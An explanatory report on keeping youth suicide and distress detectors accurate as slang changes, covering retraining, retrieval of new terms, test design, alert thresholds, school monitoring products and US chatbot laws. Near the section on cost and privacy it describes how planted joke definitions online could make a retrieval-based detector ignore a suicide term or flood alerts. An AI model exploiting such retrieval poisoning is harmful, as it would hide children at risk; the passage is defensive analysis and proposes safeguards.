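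That comparison is probably too favourable, because the researchers labelled each tweet by its similarity to the lexicon, which gave a classifier that used the lexicon an advantage. A better test used published, hand-labelled datasets. On these, the F1 for depression was 84.9% with the original adjustment and 89.2% after the researchers updated it with phrases from the new data.

This comes closest to a measured benefit of updating a mental health detector, but the new data came from different sources, so the gain can't all be attributed to newer language. The researchers also did not select young users. The system still misread regional slang, taking the British "I'm totally gutted" for physical discomfort.

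#### Retraining on recent labels

The need for retraining varies widely between tasks. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) studied eight tasks, none about mental health. Over five years, classifiers lost as little as 1 point of F1 when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews and as many as 40 when predicting the party of American politicians from their tweets. Another Twitter task, deciding whether a name referred to a person, place or organisation, lost only about 1 point a year. Developers therefore can't assume that detectors for the same platform will age at the same rate.

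*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports an even steeper decline for a classifier that predicts how users engage with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks when it was trained only once, but stayed much steadier when it was retrained every quarter on all the data so far. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which suggests that users' interests had changed as well as their vocabulary. Retraining also gave the classifier more data, which may explain part of the advantage.

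In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) trained BERT to identify which of five political forums a Reddit comment came from, using 20,000 training comments each time. Macro-F1 averaged 45.4 when the training and test comments came from the same month, compared with 43.2 when the training comments were spread over three years, a relative gain of 5.09%.

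The advantage faded quickly. A model trained on one month's comments was only 1.11% ahead of the mixed model when tested on the next month, and it usually fell behind on later months. So a school that retrained its detector only on September's messages might have a worse one by Christmas than if it had used several years of messages.

#### Pretraining on recent text

Labelled messages are scarce, so developers want models to learn from recent unlabelled text. In continued pretraining, a model trains further on its original task, such as predicting hidden words, using newer text. Developers then fine-tune it on the labelled messages they have.

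Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, trained a language model on 90 million tweets from before 2020, then updated it every three months with another 4.2 million. They measured pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts hidden words better. The model from the end of 2020 scored 4.36 on tweets from the last quarter of that year but 4.86 on tweets from a year later. The version updated through 2021 scored 4.46 on those later tweets, so the updates recovered most of the loss.

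Better word prediction doesn't necessarily make a better classifier. Röttger and Pierrehumbert trained BERT on a million extra news comments before fine-tuning it on labels from the test month. The macro-F1 was 46.0 when the extra comments came from all three years and 46.1 when they came only from the test month. Luu and colleagues likewise found that pretraining on recent text helped much less than fine-tuning on recent labels.

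Röttger and Pierrehumbert traced their result to the words the model had learned. The model mostly got better at predicting names in the news, such as that of a Supreme Court nominee. People in all five forums were using these names, so they did little to show which forum a comment came from.

Continued pretraining may work better for distress, because learning that "unalive" appears where people used to write "kill" is directly relevant to the label. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect larger gains when new words are specific to one category, but this prediction still needs testing on young people's messages.

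#### Keeping what the model already knows

A model that trains only on new examples can get worse on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Replay reduces it by mixing old training examples with new ones, for instance 2,000 labelled messages from previous years with 2,000 from this term.

Forgetting was mild in the TimeLMs experiment. A model updated one quarter at a time was about 3% worse at predicting tweets from early 2020 than a model trained on all the tweets from 2020 and 2021 together, and slightly better on tweets from late 2021. But those updates used millions of tweets, and fine-tuning on a few hundred messages full of new slang could cause more forgetting.

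Replay can also preserve outdated meanings. If an annotator labelled "day five of isolation" as loneliness in 2018, replaying that example after the pandemic teaches the model the old meaning. Developers should relabel or remove old examples containing words whose meaning has changed.

#### Looking up words at the time of use

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it current information with each message. An early alternative was to help the model work out a word's meaning from its context. In FOCUS, a method from Mei and colleagues, a model explains a phrase in an example sentence, suggests what might fit if the phrase were hidden, and tries again with other details of the sentence changed. It then combines its answers.

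Mistral-7B correctly defined 43.1% of 408 new slang terms when asked directly, 68.5% when it reasoned step by step and 76.0% with FOCUS. Claude 3 reached 89.7% with FOCUS. These scores are approximate because a definition counted as correct if another program rated it similar enough to the reference.

Newer models still need help with new words. Kim and colleagues tested three of them on Korean words that first appeared after each model's training cutoff:

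| Model | Word alone | With one example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Each figure is based on only about 50 words, and the models ran at low reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones. The words were also Korean, and few of them probably had much to do with distress. Across all the models in the study, abbreviations and blends of two words were the hardest to define, which is a problem for a detector that has to interpret "kms" and the terms that replace it.

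A model's vocabulary is also less current than its training cutoff suggests. The five models that Kim and colleagues followed over time could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. People write little about a word in its first months, so a model may have seen it only a few times in training.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, trained a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the web for suspicious terms before deciding whether a sentence was toxic. Many of these terms look harmless, such as the Chinese word for "Android", which is used as an insult for people considered low-class. The trained model caught 92.9% of 490 toxic sentences, while five commercial moderation filters caught between 0% and 26%.

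Most of the improvement came from training. The original model detected 62.1%, and the model trained without the search tool detected 87.6%. Search helped most with terms the original model didn't recognise, raising detection from 85.2% to 94.1%.

The published scores imply only two false alarms among 134 sentences that used new terms harmlessly, so the gains did not come from flagging every unfamiliar word. False alarms were probably rare because the training data included many harmless new terms. Developers of a distress detector could likewise include ordinary teenage slang in their training data.

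A correct definition doesn't settle what the writer means. Cui and colleagues describe a case in which their model identified the insulting sense of a term but judged the sentence harmless because of the playful words around it. Similarly, looking up "kms" in a dictionary won't show whether the pupil who wrote it is joking.

A detector can also use a glossary that its operator maintains. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) gives a language model a Reddit community's glossary, a message and its context, and asks it to identify the terms used in their slang sense and leave out literal uses. A school could use a similar prompt to separate "I'm dead" after a funny video from a literal statement about death.

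### Testing old and new language together

Before releasing an update, developers need to know whether it helps with new slang and whether it makes anything else worse. They can collect and label a fresh set of messages every three months, record its date, and never train on it. They should then test every new version of the detector on all the sets. Loureiro and colleagues set aside 300,000 tweets per quarter in this way, but their tweets needed no human labels because the test was to predict hidden words.

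Ordinary messages can't show why a detector failed, because messages with new slang may also be shorter or more ironic. Paired messages can. Young people write the same message in plain words, in slang that the detector should know, and in slang that appeared after its training. They also write a joking counterpart for each. In this example, the invented word "blorf" stands for new slang meaning "kill myself":

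| Wording | Sincere | Joking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "been thinking I might kill myself" | "missed the bus, might kill myself" |
| Old slang | "been thinking I might kms" | "missed the bus, might kms" |
| New slang | "been thinking I might blorf" | "missed the bus, might blorf" |

The sincere messages should contain few other signs of distress. If one ended with "nobody would miss me", a detector could flag it without knowing the slang. A second group of young people should check that the three versions mean the same thing and that the jokes sound like jokes.

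Suppose the test has 100 messages of each kind, and two detectors get these results:

| Detector | Wording | Sincere messages caught | Jokes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | 90 | 20 |
| A | Old slang | 88 | 22 |
| A | New slang | 35 | 8 |
| B | Plain | 90 | 20 |
| B | Old slang | 88 | 22 |
| B | New slang | 86 | 70 |

Detector A flags few messages containing the new word, sincere or joking, which suggests that it hasn't learned the word. Its developers should add a definition or more examples. Detector B clearly connects the word with suicide but doesn't separate jokes from sincere messages, so a definition would not help. It needs joking examples of the word, or more of the conversation.

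A detector with A's results might instead have learned the word's meaning, but also that people nearly always use it as a joke. To check, developers can run the new-slang messages again with a definition attached. If the number of sincere messages caught rises from 35 to 85, the detector hadn't learned the meaning. If it stays near 35, the detector is probably misclassifying intent. If a classifier can't use definitions, developers can have it label whether each message mentions suicide at all.

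With 100 messages of each kind, a score of 88 can vary by about six either way by chance. The difference between 90 and 88 is within that range, but the fall from 88 to 35 is far too large to be chance. Testing one new word is not enough, because a detector may happen to recognise it. Ten messages for each of ten words would be a fairer test than 100 messages for one.

The test should cover old language because an update can succeed on new slang and still make the detector worse. Suppose that 80% of a school's sincere messages use plain words, 15% use old slang and 5% use new slang. The developers retrain detector A in two ways:

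| Version | Plain | Old slang | New slang | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 88% | 35% | 87% |
| Retrained on new messages only | 84% | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| Retrained with replay | 89% | 86% | 82% | 88% |

The second version would look better on a test of new slang alone, because it catches 85% of those messages, even though it misses more distressed pupils overall than the detector it replaces. These figures are invented, but any operator could do this calculation.

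The new-slang messages from one test become the old-slang messages in a later one, so young people have to keep writing new messages. Developers should also keep the messages private, because otherwise the messages may end up in the next language model's training data.

### Cost, privacy and false definitions

Computing is usually a smaller expense than the reviewers' and young people's time, which is also harder to reduce. Loureiro and colleagues' first model took about fifteen days to train on eight graphics processors, but the later updates used far less text. Khandelwal and colleagues trained their classifiers in 40 to 55 minutes, compared with more than six to eight hours for a typical large language model.

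A team could sensibly revise the glossary every month, since that takes little work, and retrain the detector when the latest dated test shows a real drop in performance. The right interval for updating distress detectors is unknown, and the quarterly schedules in TimeLMs and the Stack Exchange study were not designed for them.

Updating also creates privacy problems. Continued pretraining needs large amounts of recent teenage writing, and language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data. Web search sends words from a pupil's message to another company. A school can avoid this by looking up new words in bulk and storing the definitions, so no search coincides with a particular child's message.

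Dated test sets contain real disclosures by children, who should be able to withdraw them. If several children do so, this year's score on the 2025 set is no longer strictly comparable with last year's, and developers have to rerun older versions of the detector on the remaining messages. Messages written for a paired test avoid this problem because they disclose nothing about anyone.

Retrieval lets outsiders influence the detector. A teenager who wants to hide a word for suicide could post a definition calling it a dance. Another could define a classmate's nickname as a word for self-harm and set off repeated alerts. Cui and colleagues accept a meaning as established if it appears on the first page of search results. This works for widely used terms, but when only a handful of pages explain a word, one joke definition might be enough to mislead the detector.

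Votes offer limited protection because readers may vote for a definition just for being funny. Kim and colleagues' approach is safer because it checks each word against dated examples of real use, and a model from a second company reviews the doubtful cases. For a distress detector, the youth panel should also confirm any definition that would cause the system to stop flagging a word. Until the panel does, the detector should keep sending messages containing that word to a human reviewer.

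## Relying less on wording, and acting when meaning is uncertain

A detector's vocabulary needs constant updating, so some researchers would rather base detection on evidence that changes more slowly than slang. Teenagers may stop using "kms" within five years, but many depressed teenagers will still sleep badly and lose interest in things they used to enjoy. A detector could look for these symptoms, read more of the conversation, or compare a teenager's current behaviour with their past behaviour.

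### Context and personal baselines

The words around a slang term are often plain. A detector that was never trained on the invented word "blorf" can still classify "missed the bus, might blorf" as a probable complaint, and "missed the bus" will probably mean the same thing in ten years.

In the Instagram study, though, reading the whole exchange raised recall for young people's own disclosures only from 73% to 79%. Some messages also have no conversation around them. Bloom and colleagues found that about 12% of the entries their lexicon flagged came from apps probably not used to talk to anyone, such as web browsers and notes.

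The time of a message is another kind of context. In both groups of older adolescents, the lexicon was most likely to flag an entry typed between midnight and 6 a.m. Unlike slang, the time doesn't go out of date, but it doesn't show whether the writer was joking.

A personal baseline compares people with themselves:

z = (today's value − the person's usual value) ÷ the person's usual day-to-day variation

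Suppose a girl averages 40 messages an evening, with a standard deviation of 10, and tonight she sends five. That is 3.5 standard deviations below her average (z = −3.5), which is very unusual for her whatever the messages say. A baseline can also help in interpreting wording. If a boy's baseline shows that he types "kms" every day, a detector can check for other changes in what he writes.

But unusual behaviour isn't necessarily distress. The girl may be at the cinema, or her friends may have moved to another app. If a measure of behaviour follows a bell curve, it will fall more than three standard deviations from normal by chance on about 0.27% of days. A school that tracked 1,000 pupils on 20 such measures, and flagged every reading that far from normal, would get about 54 chance alarms a day. It could also miss a pupil who was already depressed when monitoring began, because the depression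 would be part of the baseline.

Baselines also require far more surveillance than checking a message against a word list and then discarding it. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* describes Quinn Therapeutic, a system for high schools that collected students' social media data and showed staff a graph of each student's estimated suicide risk over time, along with the posts behind the ratings.

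The evidence that baselines can identify a crisis is still limited. The phone study of adolescents who entered hospital in a suicidal crisis included only five such cases.

### Looking for symptoms

Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, based a depression detector on the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 questionnaire. They wrote phrase patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and collected Reddit posts that matched. They then used those posts to train one classifier per symptom. A final model used only the nine symptom scores for each of a user's posts, not the words, to predict whether the user was depressed.

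This was meant to stop the model from learning shortcuts. In TRT, one of the three Reddit datasets, the depressed users came from a depression forum and the others from a general question forum, so an unrestricted model could do well by learning how the two forums differ. In the other two datasets, RSDD and eRisk, users were labelled as depressed if they said they had a diagnosis.

The table compares F1 scores for three methods: counting matched phrases, using symptom scores, and letting BERT use the text freely.

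| Trained on | Tested on | Phrase counting | Symptom scores | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

BERT did much better than symptom scores on the dataset it was trained on. On other datasets, symptom scores beat BERT by a large margin only when the training data was TRT, which had the most obvious shortcut. A version that passed on more detail about each symptom did better, beating BERT's F1 in five of the six transfers and tying in the sixth.

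BERT did worse partly because of its threshold. When it moved from TRT to eRisk, it ranked users almost as well as symptom scores did, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.85, so a better threshold would probably have closed much of the gap in F1. On RSDD, it ranked users much less well than symptom scores did, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.78.

These results support using symptom models to protect against badly constructed datasets, but they don't show that such models stay accurate for longer as language changes. All three datasets came from Reddit, and Nguyen and colleagues did not compare data from different years or study teenagers in particular.

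The researchers did test whether the classifiers could recognise unfamiliar wording, by splitting each symptom's phrases into two sets, training on one and testing on the other. F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, so the classifiers had learned more than a list of phrases. Self-harm was among the hardest symptoms to recognise, at 0.66 and 0.68. The researchers had also thought of the unfamiliar phrases themselves, which makes this an easier test than slang that nobody on the team has heard.

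Symptoms may change slowly, but a detector finds them only through words. If teenagers invent a term for lying in bed all day, a classifier that learned to recognise fatigue from the word "exhausted" may miss it. Irony is also a problem. Nguyen and colleagues removed cheerful-sounding posts from their positive examples because these were often false matches. This made the training data cleaner but also removed the kind of post in which a teenager jokes about a real symptom.

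Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, used symptoms to choose which posts to give a model. They wrote short statements based on another depression questionnaire, such as "I always cry", and kept the 16 posts from each user that were closest in meaning to these statements. The model achieved an F1 of 70.3 out of 100, compared with 62.5 when it used posts chosen by clustering.

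For early detection, the model reassesses a user's risk only when a new post is riskier than one of the posts it has kept. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid raising an alert over a single gloomy post, since people without depression also have bad days and depressive symptoms usually persist.

Newer work needs less training data. In the eRisk competitions from 2023 to 2025, teams searched for sentences relevant to each of 21 depression symptoms, and recent language models can label symptoms or emotions from instructions alone. Such a model may recognise a symptom in wording that no researcher listed. But it still depends on having learned the words, so vocabulary updates are needed alongside symptom models.

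### Asking what the writer meant

Unlike a program scanning a laptop, an assistant can ask, "Are you joking, or is some of that true?" If it doesn't know a word, it can also ask what the word means.

Some adults worry that asking teenagers about suicide could give them the idea, but a randomised trial published by Madelyn Gould and colleagues in 2005 found no clear evidence of this. The trial involved 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half received a survey with questions about suicide, and half received one without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the second reported having had suicidal thoughts since the survey, a difference small enough to be chance. Among students with symptoms of depression, those asked about suicide seemed less distressed than those who weren't.

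Dazzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 review of 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about suicide. This is good evidence that asking is safe in surveys and clinics. An assistant may be talking to a teenager who is alone at 2 a.m., but even then, replying badly to the teenager's answer is probably more dangerous than asking.

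The wording of a question can affect the answer. Rose McCabe and colleagues studied recordings of psychiatric appointments and reported in 2017 that most questions about suicidal thoughts invited a "no", as in "no thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients were more likely to deny such thoughts when asked this way. Asking a young person "You're joking, right?" likewise invites them to say that nothing is wrong.

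Assistants' replies don't seem to include follow-up questions very often. OLMo 2 rarely invited simulated clients to say more about past self-injury, and follow-up questions almost disappeared from ChatGPT's replies after its teen version launched.

The school app Alongside routinely asks students whether it has understood them, as Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. When the safety monitor detects a possible risk, the chatbot says it is concerned about serious harm and asks "did I get that right?" A student who says yes chooses what is happening from a list. If the problem is severe, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives a crisis line number and helps write a safety plan, while the app alerts school staff. If the student says no, one of the company's clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours.

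The review is a sensible precaution because students know that disclosing risk ends confidentiality, so a student who doesn't want the school involved has a strong reason to deny being at risk. But if the denial is false, 24 hours is a long time to wait for the review.

Cohen and colleagues measured changes in students' distress but did not measure the accuracy of the safety question. Distress fell slightly after one month among 43 students, but did not fall significantly after three months among 85. The study had no control group, and some of its authors work for Alongside.

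When a teenager writes "jk" after a disclosure, an assistant is in much the same position as when a student answers no. In the phone study, about 34 of every 100 messages that GPT-4o mini labelled as sincere really were. Suppose an assistant asks the writers of 100 such messages whether they meant it. If 20 of the 34 sincere writers say yes, and three of the others say yes as a prank or by mistake, a yes raises the chance of sincerity from 34% to 87%. A no lowers it only to 18%, because 14 of the 77 people who said no were sincere.

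The assistant shouldn't treat a retraction as proof of a joke, or interrogate someone who was joking. It could accept the answer, mention that help is available, and leave an opening such as "If any of it was true, you can tell me." It should also stay alert to signs of distress in later messages.

Questions can also become tiresome. Only about 8% of the entries the phone study's lexicon flagged were sincere statements of current suicidal thoughts, so an assistant that asked about every flagged entry would ask roughly twelve unnecessary questions for each necessary one.

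### Setting a threshold for each action

Twelve unnecessary questions may be acceptable, but twelve unnecessary police visits would not be. An operator therefore needs a separate threshold for each action. Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that a message is sincere exceeds:

threshold = cost if wrong ÷ (cost if wrong + benefit if right)

The figures below are invented, and one unit is the annoyance of one unnecessary question. The last two columns show the net benefit for 100 messages. The first of these assumes that 8% of the messages are sincere, the share among those the lexicon flagged. The second assumes 34%, the share among the flagged messages that GPT-4o mini kept.

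| Action | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Threshold | Net result at 8% | Net result at 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | 40 | 1 | 2% | +228 | +1,294 |
| Hotline number | 50 | 3 | 6% | +124 | +1,502 |
| Human review | 100 | 10 | 9% | −120 | +2,740 |
| Alert to parents | 150 | 60 | 29% | −4,320 | +1,140 |
| Police visit | 160 | 400 | 71% | −35,520 | −20,960 |

With these costs, asking a question is the best response to a lexicon flag, and human review is best once the model has filtered the flags. Alerting parents at 34% is better than doing nothing but worse than human review.

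Severity matters as well as probability. If a teenager seems to be making an attempt, the benefit of a police visit might be 5,000 units, and the threshold for sending one would fall to about 7%. Alerting a violent parent may do more harm than good. An operator also needs trustworthy probabilities, which the overconfident models in Pall and Yadav's audit didn't provide.

Some evidence suggests that hotlines help. The United States launched the 988 crisis line in July 2022, and by the end of 2024 the youth suicide rate was 11% below projections, according to the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*. The fall was sharpest in states that answered more 988 calls. The researchers based their projections on trends before the launch (AJMC, 2026). Other changes after the pandemic could have contributed, but the pattern across states makes the hotline a more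 plausible cause. The study doesn't show how many teenagers call when a chatbot gives them the number.

Referral information also goes out of date. AJMC reports that 988's dedicated service for LGBTQ+ young people closed in July 2025, so a chatbot relying on older text could still direct a teenager to it.

### What school monitoring has found

School monitoring companies have used such alerts on a large scale. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that about 1,500 American school districts use Gaggle to monitor roughly 6 million students. Gaggle's software scans what students write or search for on school devices and accounts. Its employees review possible problems and alert the school if they think one is serious. They phone school officials about imminent danger and may call the police if nobody answers.

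Even with this review, many alerts are mistaken. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were about homework. The alerts covered nudity and violence as well as distress, so these figures don't measure precision for distress alone.

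In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment. One counsellor received three or four alerts a month, and the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. The counsellor called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm", and said that families often hadn't known about the problem. The district was paying $328,036 for three years of the service, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor.

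Missed cases are much harder to count, because a school has no record of them when the software sends no alert. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If Vancouver's teenagers are similar, many of those with suicidal thoughts probably never set off an alert. Some may have written nothing on a school device, so the survey doesn't show how many cases the software missed.

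An alert can have severe consequences. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these may have saved lives, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye says that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old spent a night in jail over an offensive joke about killing people, which was treated as a threat. A school could similarly misread a joke about suicide as a sign of distress. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the Tennessee school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

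Schools may also turn to the police because alerts arrive outside school hours. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts using Beacon, a monitoring product from GoGuardian, often rely on local police to check on students after hours. If students on school devices resemble the adolescents in the phone study, messages about suicide are most likely after midnight, when counsellors are asleep. A school could rely less on police by paying for a clinician to be on call overnight.

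Companies and schools argue that the benefits outweigh these harms. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. GoGuardian claims that Beacon has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020, according to The Pitch. We can't tell from these counts how many students would have come to harm without an alert.

The main statistical evidence comes from a preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compares 65 counties with sustained Beacon use to 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the rates were 26.4% lower on average in the Beacon counties. GoGuardian (2025) cites the finding as part of a "proven track record of helping save lives".

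"Proven" is too strong, because counties that bought and kept the software may also have hired more counsellors or recovered differently from the pandemic. The preprint itself says that causal conclusions are limited. The effect is also surprisingly large. If Beacon covered half the young people in those counties and helped only them, the suicide rate among those covered would have to be about 53% lower to produce that effect.

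The school district in Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon, and the company credits its efforts with reducing the number to zero. At that average, a year with no suicides would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Several years without one would be stronger evidence, but a district that buys software after an unusually bad period can expect some improvement anyway.

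Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school surveillance measurably reduces suicide or violence. They quote a 2023 RAND study that found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, says that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors.

### Whether monitoring drives distress out of sight

Young people might also learn to hide from monitoring, which would make distress harder to detect. The Vancouver counsellor who praised Gaggle said students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". In Owasso, Oklahoma, a student who learned about the software stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

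The damage would not appear in a detector's test scores. If 30% of distressed messages move to private phones, a detector that catches 86% of the rest catches only about 60% of the total (0.86 × 0.7). Its measured recall stays at 86%, because the missing messages aren't in the data.

By contrast, a middle school student near Seattle who may have been a trafficking victim typed messages knowing that a staff member would read them. The district's former superintendent described this as the student's way of asking for help. Other students may be relieved when a counsellor approaches them first.

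These are individual cases that don't show how often students hide distress or use monitoring to ask for help. Concealment is probably common where an alert leads to punishment or exposes a secret. In the Vancouver records, at least six students had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. The district then accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. A student who heard about either incident would have good reason to write elsewhere.

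Keeping the monitoring secret would prevent workarounds only until students found out. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student that an assignment on mental health would be confidential, unaware of the monitoring software Gaggle, which alerted school officials. The school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023 because of the risks of outing students and damaging their trust in adults, although most staff surveyed had found it helpful.

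*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites research in which most parents, teachers and administrators supported monitoring for risks of harm, while students' attitudes were mixed. Patterson argues that school devices aren't the place for unlimited self-exploration because schools may be liable if they miss a threat. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring school equipment for threats, but it is weaker when a student's school laptop is their only computer.

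RAND advises schools to tell families about monitoring, explain any opt-out and track what happens to students after an alert, according to K-12 Dive. To find out whether monitoring leads students to hide distress, districts could introduce it at different times in different schools and survey students anonymously before and after. If students reported as much distress as before while alerts fell, they would probably be writing about it somewhere else.

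### What the law requires of chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. General assistants such as ChatGPT may well be covered, but programs that only scan students' writing are not.

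An operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

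Twelve states had passed similar laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Those in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York's law has applied since November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require further steps for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis.

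California has since gone further with Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died in 2025. It became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Its requirements include independent audits and notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. An operator must also notify a parent if it knows that a child has self-harmed. Because a threat must be "credible", operators can ignore an obvious joke, but they will have to decide how sure they need to be before notifying a parent.

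SB 243 sets no minimum recall or precision and doesn't mention slang or coded terms. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This count doesn't measure how many users in distress a chatbot failed to recognise. It would be high for a chatbot that gave a hotline number to everyone who typed "kms" and low for one that missed most veiled disclosures.
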